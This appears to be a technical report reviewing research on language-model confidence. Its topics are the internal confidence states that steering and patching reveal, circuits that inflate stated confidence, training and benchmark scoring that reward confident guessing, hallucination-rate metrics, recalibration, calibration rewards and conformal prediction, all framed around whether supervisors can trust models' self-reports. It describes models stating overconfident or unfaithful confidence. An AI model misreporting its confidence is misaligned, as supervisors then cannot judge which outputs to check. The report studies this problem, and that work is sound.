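Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran their main tests on the company's open model Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The model answered trivia questions. It then received a prompt with the question, its answer, a line break and a request to rate its confidence in the answer, without writing out any reasoning, using one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings were moderately informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

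The line break matters because a language model's activations at a token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. At the line break, the model has processed the whole answer but has not yet reached the request for a rating, so any confidence information there cannot depend on that request. The rating comes from the last token of the prompt, a colon. The token just after the line break served as a control.

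Steering means adding a chosen pattern to the activations. To get the pattern, the researchers averaged the activations for 25 answers with very high ratings and subtracted the average for 25 with very low ratings. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference reflected confidence rather than correctness. Adding this pattern at the line break raised ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35. Steering the control token had no effect.

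Patching tests whether one position holds enough information to restore a rating. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, which pushed confidence down to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at one position in one layer. Restoring the line break's activations in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token's activations recovered none.

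Noising, the reverse test, keeps the answer intact but replaces the activations at one position with an average over other trials. Doing this at the line break disrupted some of the ratings, so the model normally uses the information there, but other positions can partly make up for its loss.

The line break might still store the content of the answer rather than confidence in it. To check, the researchers copied the line break's activations from one question's trial into another's. Activations from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. These shifts were larger than the disruption caused by swaps between trials with similar confidence. Since the question and answer in the receiving trial had not changed, the swap must have transferred confidence or something closely tied to it.

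Finally, the researchers traced the route by blocking attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked route | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From question and answer to final colon | About 10%, as in the control | None |
| From line break to final colon | About 21% | 30–36 |
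| From answer to line break | About 20% | 22–28 |

This order fits the stored-confidence account, with information passing from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. But with the longer prompt, much of the information reached the rating through other tokens, including those of the request. Preventing every later token from attending to the answer changed 70% of ratings, and 40% still changed when the line break alone could attend to it. The model may therefore do some of the assessment while processing the request.

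The main results also held for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and for the smaller model Qwen 2.5 7B. They largely held for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before answering. In Magistral, overwriting the line break had no effect, probably because the written reasoning also carried the confidence information.

Kumaran and colleagues found that six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as the mean and the minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering the activations at the token just before the answer, which produce the answer's first word, did not change stated confidence. These results count against the view that stated confidence is a simple readout of fluency.

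However, it doesn't show that the additional information makes the ratings more accurate. Mean token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71).

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

An internal confidence state would matter more to a supervisor if it also affected what the model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four options and then with a fifth that let the model abstain. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, token probabilities from the first round predicted abstention in the second much better than question difficulty did. The model abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

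The researchers could directly steer whether Gemma 3 27B answered or abstained. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. They attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence between answering and abstaining, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

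That split is less informative than it looks because the measure of confidence overlapped with the decision it was meant to explain. Gemma chose whichever option had the highest probability, and the measure included the probability of the abstention option. The steering pattern also came from trials that differed in how strongly the model preferred its best answer to abstaining. The experiment shows that this pattern controls abstention, but the pattern may represent a general inclination to answer as well as confidence in a particular answer.

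Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after accounting for token probabilities, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran (2026) examined this mismatch in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Models answered a question and rated their confidence without knowing that a second decision would follow. They then chose between showing the answer to a fictitious user and replacing it with "I don't know". Across eight model-dataset combinations, the AUROC of verbal ratings was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for predicting this choice than for predicting correctness. For token probabilities, the difference was near zero or negative in seven of the eight.

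An honest but noisy estimate of correctness could produce the same gap. If a model withholds an answer whenever its confidence rating is low, the rating will predict that choice well no matter how poorly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the choice but distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. In tests on four reasoning models, stated confidence also matched the later choice more closely than it matched correctness.

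Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects "commit-readiness", a disposition to stand by an answer. Despite its name, commit-readiness is not a readiness signal, because it doesn't estimate whether the model will complete a task. The result suggests a different reading of the 38% of variance in the earlier study. The model may well evaluate its answer after giving it, but much of that evaluation may be about whether to stand by the answer rather than whether it is true.

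### How the report distorts what is inside

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence, using two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They started from confident wrong answers, replaced each one in the prompt with the correct answer, and kept the cases where this sharply lowered the model's tendency to state a high confidence number. They then traced which connections in the network accounted for the drop. The 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, reproduced most of the inflation. Removing them cut the models' preference for high numbers over low ones by 74% to 79%.

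The researchers then tested whether this circuit responded to the truth of an answer. In one of their examples, the question asks for Henry Feilden's occupation and the model has answered "architect". They tried four kinds of replacement, and measured the average change in the gap between the model's raw scores for high and low numbers:

| Kind of replacement | Example | Correct? | Average change |
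|---|---|---|---|
| Standard correct answer | Politician | Yes | −8.50 |
| Same answer in other words | Political leader | Yes | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | No | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | Board game | No | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whether the replacement was right or wrong. In these cases, the circuit raised confidence in the model's own answer regardless of whether it was correct. But in cases where a correct replacement had raised confidence, the researchers found a different circuit, and the ten most important components of the two circuits did not overlap.

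Weakening the ten main components made stated confidence much better calibrated. On one set of trivia questions, Llama's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.020. A slightly weaker adjustment had a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146 compared with 0.161. The last improvement in calibration therefore probably reduced discrimination between right and wrong answers.

In small models, stated confidence may barely vary. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions, with a minimal request for confidence as a percentage. On average, they stated at least 95% for 91.7% of their answers, which leaves little variation for recalibration to use. Asking for one of ten verbal confidence classes instead didn't help, because it reduced the accuracy of five of the models to below 5%. These results cover only two prompts,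 and a more detailed one might elicit more informative confidence ratings from the same models.

A second study by Cacioli, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), compared stated confidence with internal signals in Gemma 3 4B. The model's stated confidence was at the ceiling for 97.7% of answers and had an AUROC of 0.554. Classifiers trained on its activations reached AUROCs of 0.619 to 0.837, depending on the layer and token. The activations therefore contained information about correctness that the stated confidence did not convey.

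Cacioli then tried to train the model to state its confidence. The model answered each training question ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence it should state, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The pre-registered version used only questions for which the model's most common answer was correct, so nearly all the targets were high, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. When Cacioli afterwards included the other questions too, the AUROC rose to 0.774 on new questions. A control model trained with the same targets in shuffled order stayed at 0.501.

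The successful version was not part of the original plan and used only one model. It was also crude, since its stated confidence was almost always either 5% or 95%. Answers given at 5% were right 22.3% of the time, and those given at 95% were right 77.1% of the time. Accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, so the training changed the answers as well as the confidence.

In other cases, stated confidence keeps the order of the internal signal but distorts its scale. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied forecasts that a model made after written reasoning. The model's stated probabilities and a classifier trained on its activations were equally good at separating events that happened from events that didn't, with AUROCs of about 0.76. But forecasts with a stated probability of 93% came true only 70% of the time, and expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.093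 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the classifier. The classifier was trained on known outcomes, which may explain its better calibration, so the result doesn't show that the model held a well-calibrated probability and then exaggerated it.

Such distortions may arise because models represent accuracy and stated confidence separately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that both could be predicted from the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, but along nearly perpendicular directions. Moving the activations along one direction would hardly change the output of a classifier that uses the other. Accuracy and stated confidence can still be correlated across questions, so the stated number may be informative despite this geometry.

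*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) studied 30 models and found that stated confidence was only weakly associated with token probabilities from case to case. The association was stronger on easier questions.

### Matching words to internal uncertainty

Most models do little to express uncertainty unless asked. Liu and colleagues measured faithfulness, or how closely expressed confidence matches internal confidence, in 16 models, giving equal weight to every level of internal confidence. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, because its faithfulness on each answer equals its internal confidence, which averages 0.5 under this weighting. Without a request to express uncertainty, the models' average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of several simple requests for each dataset, they were between 0.50 and 0.62.

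The MetaFaith method uses a second language model to write a standing instruction for the first. The most effective version describes the first model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. On one set of trivia questions, it raised GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score from 0.57 to 0.75. Instructions with the hedging examples alone reached 0.68 to 0.69, so the examples probably account for most of the gain. Across datasets, the method largely preserved accuracy.

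Methods designed to match confidence to correctness did not reliably improve faithfulness. One prompting method, which has the model first state relevant facts and reflect on them, reduced GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness on the same questions from 0.57 to 0.21.

Liu and colleagues infer a model's internal confidence from how consistently it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. By this measure, if a model makes the same error every time, the wording that best matches its internal confidence is also the most certain wording.

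### From an internal state to a trustworthy report

Even if a model has an internal confidence state and does not deliberately misreport it, a supervisor needs several further premises to conclude that the model's report is trustworthy.

The best-supported claim is that an internal state exists. Researchers could predict Gemma 3 27B's confidence ratings from its activations, shift the ratings by steering, and transfer them between questions. It is less certain what the state represents, since an inclination to stand by an answer could produce much of the same evidence.

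For stated confidence to reflect an internal state, that state must also determine what the model reports. In Gemma it partly did, but the circuit that Zhao and colleagues found adds confidence to whatever answer the model has given. In most of Cacioli's small models, stated confidence hardly varied, so it could carry very little information about any internal state.

The internal state must also track correctness. In the abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues, activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, no better than token probabilities. The classifiers in Cacioli's study did better, but they were trained on answers already marked right or wrong. This shows that activations contain information about correctness, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information when it rates itself.

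Even if the state influences the report and also tracks correctness, the report need not track correctness. Let *a* be the correlation between report and state, and *b* the correlation between state and correctness. The correlation between report and correctness can then lie anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.5, this ranges from −0.27 to 0.97. The lower end is possible because the report may reflect a different part of the state from the part that concerns correctness. Kumaran's results suggest that something similar but less extreme happens when stated confidence follows willingness to commit.

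If a model's stated confidence perfectly matched its internal state, this problem would disappear, but the internal state could still be wrong. For example, the model could be certain that Sydney is Australia's capital.

A model's stated confidence can be accurate without being faithful to its internal confidence. In Cacioli's training data, the target confidence was 5% for a question to which the model gave the same wrong answer ten times. By Liu and colleagues' measure, the model's internal confidence in that answer was 100%. A model that learned to state 5% in such cases would be less faithful but more useful to a supervisor deciding what to check.

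The evidence also may not apply to the system that a supervisor uses. The experiments that changed activations used open models with 3 to 31 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. In most of them, the models answered trivia or multiple-choice questions in a few words, without written reasoning. An agent's confidence in a long piece of work may arise differently, as the results for Magistral suggest. Kumaran and colleagues also kept the wording fixed within each prompt format, so it is unknown whether an instruction to sound confident would change the stored assessment or only the number the model reports.

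## How confidence is calibrated

Language models tend to state more confidence than their results justify, partly because of how developers train and test them. Developers can reduce this gap by rewarding accurate confidence during training, or by adjusting the models' confidence scores afterwards using cases with known outcomes.

### Why models come out overconfident

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. At this stage, its token probabilities are often well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but its calibration worsened after reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

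Even a well-calibrated pretrained model gives false answers. If its training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model can only spread its probability over many dates, so the date it gives is usually wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model's probabilities may still be accurate, at perhaps 1 in 365 for each date, but its answer is overconfident if it outputs "March 7" without indicating that uncertainty.

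Later training could teach the model to express its doubt, but most tests give no credit for this. Under the usual scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by such scores, so they can end up favoring models that guess, even if those models never train on the benchmarks.

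*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

Training on human preferences can add to the problem. People compare two responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to give the preferred responses higher scores, and the assistant learns to produce responses that score well. Suppose raters often can't tell which of two answers is right, and in those cases choose the more assured one 60% of the time. In the usual scoring model, the log odds of preferring one response equal the difference between the two scores. Assurance alone then raises a response's score by ln(0.6/0.4)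 ≈ 0.41, whether or not the answer is true.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which initially well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning. The GPT-4 results fit this pattern, although they don't separate the effect of raters' preferences from the effect of other rewards.

### When answering pays

A penalty for wrong answers can remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question, along with the scoring: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

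$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p(1-t) - (1-p)t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

An answer's expected score is positive only when *p*, its chance of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*, so the model should answer only then. For *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so "I don't know" is better. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) Ordinary accuracy is the case *t* = 0, where even a wild guess is worth making because wrong answers lose no points.

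A model can follow this rule without stating a probability. To test whether it does, an evaluator can ask the same questions at several thresholds and check how often the model is right when it answers.

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. The model answers a question twice, and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Four models answered SimpleQA with and without this safeguard:

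| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | With safeguard | Score, stated penalty of 1 | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for each. With a stated penalty, it improved every score.

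The models abstained more as the stated stakes rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although answering raised the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. The experiment shows how scoring can favour one system over another. It didn't involve training a model under the new scoring, so it doesn't establish how much overconfidence that would remove.

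### What hallucination rates measure

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, applies a penalty of this kind to current models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The main score runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining carries no penalty. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5.

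The current version dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. The lowest hallucination rates are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

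Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial answers} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate's denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate measures how often the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining on the remaining questions. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 90 right. Its hallucination rate is 10/10, or 100%. A second model gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 50. Its rate is 10/60, or 17%, although it made the same number of errors and a smaller share of its answers were right (80% against 90%).

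Neither rate depends on any stated probability. If the first model stated 90% for each answer and the second stated 80%, both would be perfectly calibrated. If both stated 100%, both would be overconfident, but their hallucination rates would stay the same. A high rate can result from following the scoring rule correctly. At *t* = 0.5, a model with a 60% chance of being right on every question should answer them all, which would make its hallucination rate 100%.

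Results for two Anthropic models show that the hallucination rate can change while the net score stays the same. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for Fable 5. These figures imply that, per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and about as many more wrong ones, so the two models' net scores were level. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate rose to 50%, and attributes the rise to the model answering more often when uncertain.

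The lowest rates have fallen substantially, although the comparison is rough because the questions changed. In November 2025, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis (2025) reported was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

Developers also publish their own hallucination rates, which can change after publication. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that, within about three hours, the reported rate fell from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The apparent improvement from Sol to Astra thus grew from about threefold to nearly fivefold. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of performance.

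### Adjusting the numbers after training

A developer or supervisor can use past cases with stated probabilities and known outcomes to fit a function that converts each stated probability into a better-calibrated one. Three common choices are temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. The first two work with log odds, which for a probability *q* are logit(*q*) = ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). The inverse function, σ, turns log odds back into a probability.

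Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a single number *T*:

$$q' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(q)}{T}\right)$$

A *T* above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%, which reduces confidence in answers rated above that level. Platt scaling fits both a slope *w* and a shift *b*:

$$q' = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot \mathrm{logit}(q) + b\bigr)$$

Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It finds the function *g* that minimises the squared error on the past cases, provided that *g* never decreases:

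$$\min_g \sum_i \bigl(g(q_i) - o_i\bigr)^2 \quad \text{with } g(a) \le g(b) \text{ whenever } a < b$$

Suppose a coding agent gave 100 past tasks a 90% chance of success, and 75 succeeded. It gave another 100 tasks a 50% chance, and 25 succeeded. The best-fitting temperature is 2, which takes the square root of the odds. Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so 90% becomes 75%. The 50% rating stays the same because even odds have a logit of 0, which is 0 at any temperature.

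Platt scaling can correct both groups. The best fit has *w* = 1 and *b* = −ln 3, which divides the odds by three. Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, or 75%, and even odds become 1 to 3, or 25%. Isotonic regression gives the same two values because they are the two groups' success rates and already rise with stated confidence.

| | As stated | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 tasks (75% succeed) | 90% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
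| Other 100 tasks (25% succeed) | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.230 | 0.219 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the cases. An increasing function *g* preserves that order, since *g*(*a*) is greater than *g*(*b*) exactly when *a* is greater than *b*. The functions above therefore change what the numbers mean but not which tasks a supervisor would check first.

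This rule has exceptions. Isotonic regression can create ties. If the tasks rated 50% had succeeded more often than those rated 90%, it would have merged the two groups and given both the same value. Platt scaling reverses the order if the fitted slope is negative.

When a model chooses among several options, temperature scaling never changes which option ranks first, but it can change which of two questions has the higher confidence. Suppose a model gives its top option 60% on one question, with four other options at 10% each, and 55% on another, with one other option at 45%. A temperature of 2 lowers the 60% to 38% and the 55% to 53%, so the second question now has the higher confidence.

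Models that often state 100% confidence are harder to correct with temperature or Platt scaling. The log odds of 100% are infinite, so both methods leave it unchanged unless someone first replaces it with a value such as 99%. Isotonic regression can correct it directly, but it estimates more values and so needs more past cases. Yeh and colleagues compared these three methods and a fourth, which replaces each score with the success rate for its range, and found that Platt scaling consistently worked best on their data. Any of these corrections may stop working if conditions change after deployment.

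### Rewarding accurate confidence during training

Recalibration can't add information that the stated numbers lack, but training might. Damani and colleagues had a model reason in writing, give an answer and state a confidence *q*. They rewarded correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence. With *o* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

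Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right. The expected squared error is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), as in the derivation of the Brier score's propriety, so the expected reward is

$$E[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence *q* equal to *p*, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60%, but 0.20 if it states 100%.

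The correctness and squared-error terms of the reward are both necessary. With correctness alone, the expected reward is *p*, the probability that the answer is correct, whatever confidence the model states, so nothing discourages it from always stating 100%. With the squared error alone, an answer whose stated confidence equals *p* earns −*p*(1 − *p*) on average. That is −0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and 0 for one that is certain to be wrong, so a model could maximise its reward by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

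Some other proper scoring rules fail even when combined with a reward for correctness. If the penalty is the logarithmic score, an accurately rated answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, again less than a deliberately false one. The real answer earns more only if its chance of being correct is above about 65%. Damani and colleagues show that the penalty must be bounded, as squared error is.

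They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. In some of the questions, they had removed one or both of those paragraphs, so that the model couldn't always know the answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets:

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
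|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same model, separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The second row is what we would expect from a model that states about 100% confidence every time, since its ECE equals its error rate and its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. The combined reward lowered accuracy on the training task by about one point and corrected nearly all of the calibration error. Unlike recalibration, it also improved discrimination.

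Most of the gain came from the reward, not from having the model write about its uncertainty. When the researchers left out the written analysis, ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to write one reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The improvement carried over to other datasets, but an ECE of 0.21 is still large. On unfamiliar questions, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers, so that their probabilities added up to more than 100%. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the combined reward reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. A separate classifier matched that ECE and had a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67).

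### Supervising confidence during reasoning

The combined reward evaluates confidence only once, after the answer. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) evaluates it at several points in the model's written reasoning. At each point, the researchers cut the reasoning short, have the model give several immediate answers, and record how often it is right. They train a small classifier to predict this success rate from the model's activations.

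The reward depends on the classifier's average confidence at the points where at least half of the forced answers were right, minus its average at the other points. Training adds a multiple of this margin to the reward for a correct final answer, which favours reasoning in which promising and unpromising stages are easy to tell apart. The classifier derives this confidence from the model's activations, not from anything the model states.

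Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the method had an accuracy of 61.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.091, compared with 62.1% and 0.130 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The model's ECE was 0.101 before either kind of training, so much of the method's advantage came from avoiding the increase that ordinary training caused. On one competition set, however, ordinary training had the lower ECE, at 0.045 compared with 0.070. The clearest gain outside mathematics was on coding problems, where ECE fell from 0.130 to 0.051.

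These results partly conflict with those of Damani and colleagues. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the combined reward had an ECE of 0.189, worse than ordinary training. When they varied the weight of the squared-error term, calibration improved only when accuracy fell. But they started from a different model, which had already learned to reason at length. They also measured confidence differently, using stated confidence for the combined reward and a trained classifier for ordinary training, which may explain part of the difference. Together, the results suggest that a calibration reward can work well, but a developer can't assume it will work on a new model.

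### How fine-tuning disturbs confidence scores

Organisations often adapt a finished model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on example inputs and outputs. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested how fine-tuning affects confidence scores computed from token probabilities or from agreement among samples. It covered six models, twelve scores and three tasks (translation, question answering and mathematics), for 216 combinations. The score got worse in 112 of them and better in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the cases that got worse and 47 of those that got better. The original model's results didn't predict whether a score would improve or worsen.

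The paper calls this property calibration, but its measure depends on how well the scores rank outputs by quality, which this report calls discrimination. That makes the result more serious for a supervisor, because recalibration can't restore a lost ranking.

In one example, a model correctly answered, with a confidence of 0.39, that lightning can strike twice in the same place. After fine-tuning, it answered with a confidence of 0.70 that lightning never does. The scores partly reflected how similar an output was to the training examples, regardless of its quality. How well the scores separated good outputs from bad ones (discrimination) could also change a lot from one pass through the training data to the next. A supervisor therefore needs to test the scores again after each round of fine-tuning, even if the model's answers have improved.

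### Turning calibrated numbers back into words

Recalibration changes a number, but many responses express confidence in words. A claim that a patch "will almost certainly work" has to be reworded if the corrected estimate is 75%. Yeh and colleagues built a method for this rewording that accounts for differences in how readers interpret the same phrase.

Their method represents the confidence a response conveys as a distribution over the probabilities that different readers might take from it. The distribution has a mean μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when readers agree more. Platt scaling corrects the mean and leaves the concentration unchanged. Suppose readers take a response to mean 90% on average, with a concentration of 10. In the usual notation, this is a Beta(9, 1) distribution. The Platt correction from the coding example lowers the mean to 75%, so the distribution becomes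 Beta(7.5, 2.5).

The method then searches a list of hedging expressions, each with its own distribution, for those closest to the corrected distribution, and a language model rewrites the response with them. On questions like those used to fit the correction, this reduced calibration error by up to 58% across five families of models and three datasets. However, the researchers used language models in place of readers both to build the list and to evaluate the results, so the figures show that the wording matched the corrected numbers as other models interpret it.

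### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a supervisor a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. It works with any confidence score, even a badly calibrated one.

Suppose a model estimates which part of a program contains a bug, and there are 99 past bugs with known causes. For each past bug, the supervisor computes an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true location. The supervisor then uses the 90th smallest score as a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85, the list for a new bug includes every location to which the model gives at least 15%. If the model gives 62% to authentication, 21% to the database, 12% to the cache and 5% to logging, the list contains authentication and the database.

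In general, with *n* past cases and a permitted miss rate α, the cutoff is the *k*-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee is

$$P(\text{true answer is in the list}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The proof assumes only that the new case comes from the same source as the past ones, so every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new bug's error score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes the true location. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the lists become longer and less useful. A related method, conformal risk control, sets limits on error rates, and Wang and colleagues report that better-calibrated confidence made it more efficient.

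The 90% is an average over past samples as well as new cases. If a supervisor keeps using one cutoff from 99 bugs, its long-run coverage may differ from 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

The guaranteed coverage is also an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose that 80% of bugs are routine and the list contains the true location for 97.5% of them, while the other 20% are unusual and the list contains it for only 60%. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%, as guaranteed. But when a supervisor looks at an unusual bug, there is a 40% chance that the true location is missing from the list.

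A short list can still leave out the correct answer. If a model gives Sydney a 98% probability of being the capital of Australia, the same cutoff produces a list containing only Sydney, even though the capital is Canberra. The guarantee still holds because it allows one miss in ten.

A supervisor can get a separate guarantee for each group of cases, such as unusual bugs, by computing a cutoff from past cases in that group alone. At the 90% level, each group needs at least nine past cases, because with fewer the procedure has to list every option. The supervisor must also be able to identify a case's group before knowing the answer. Dividing cases more and more finely would eventually leave one case per group, with no past outcomes to learn from. Without further assumptions about the data, no procedure can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual case unless its lists are often too long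 to be useful.

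## Readiness estimates before, during and after a task

Most of the methods described so far rate an existing answer. A supervisor who gives an agent a longer task also needs a readiness signal to decide whether to let it start and whether to let it continue, when there is little or no output to rate.

### Capability, step confidence and permission

Capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, and researchers usually measure it as a success rate over many tasks. Readiness concerns whether the system can do one particular task with the information, tools and time it has now.

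A task from Kaddour and colleagues illustrates the difference. The agent had to add a dark-mode option to qutebrowser, a web browser built on Chromium. Before any code was written, an estimating agent put the chance of success at 45%. It said the main risk was that the patch needed the exact name of a Chromium setting, and the agent had no reference in which to look it up.

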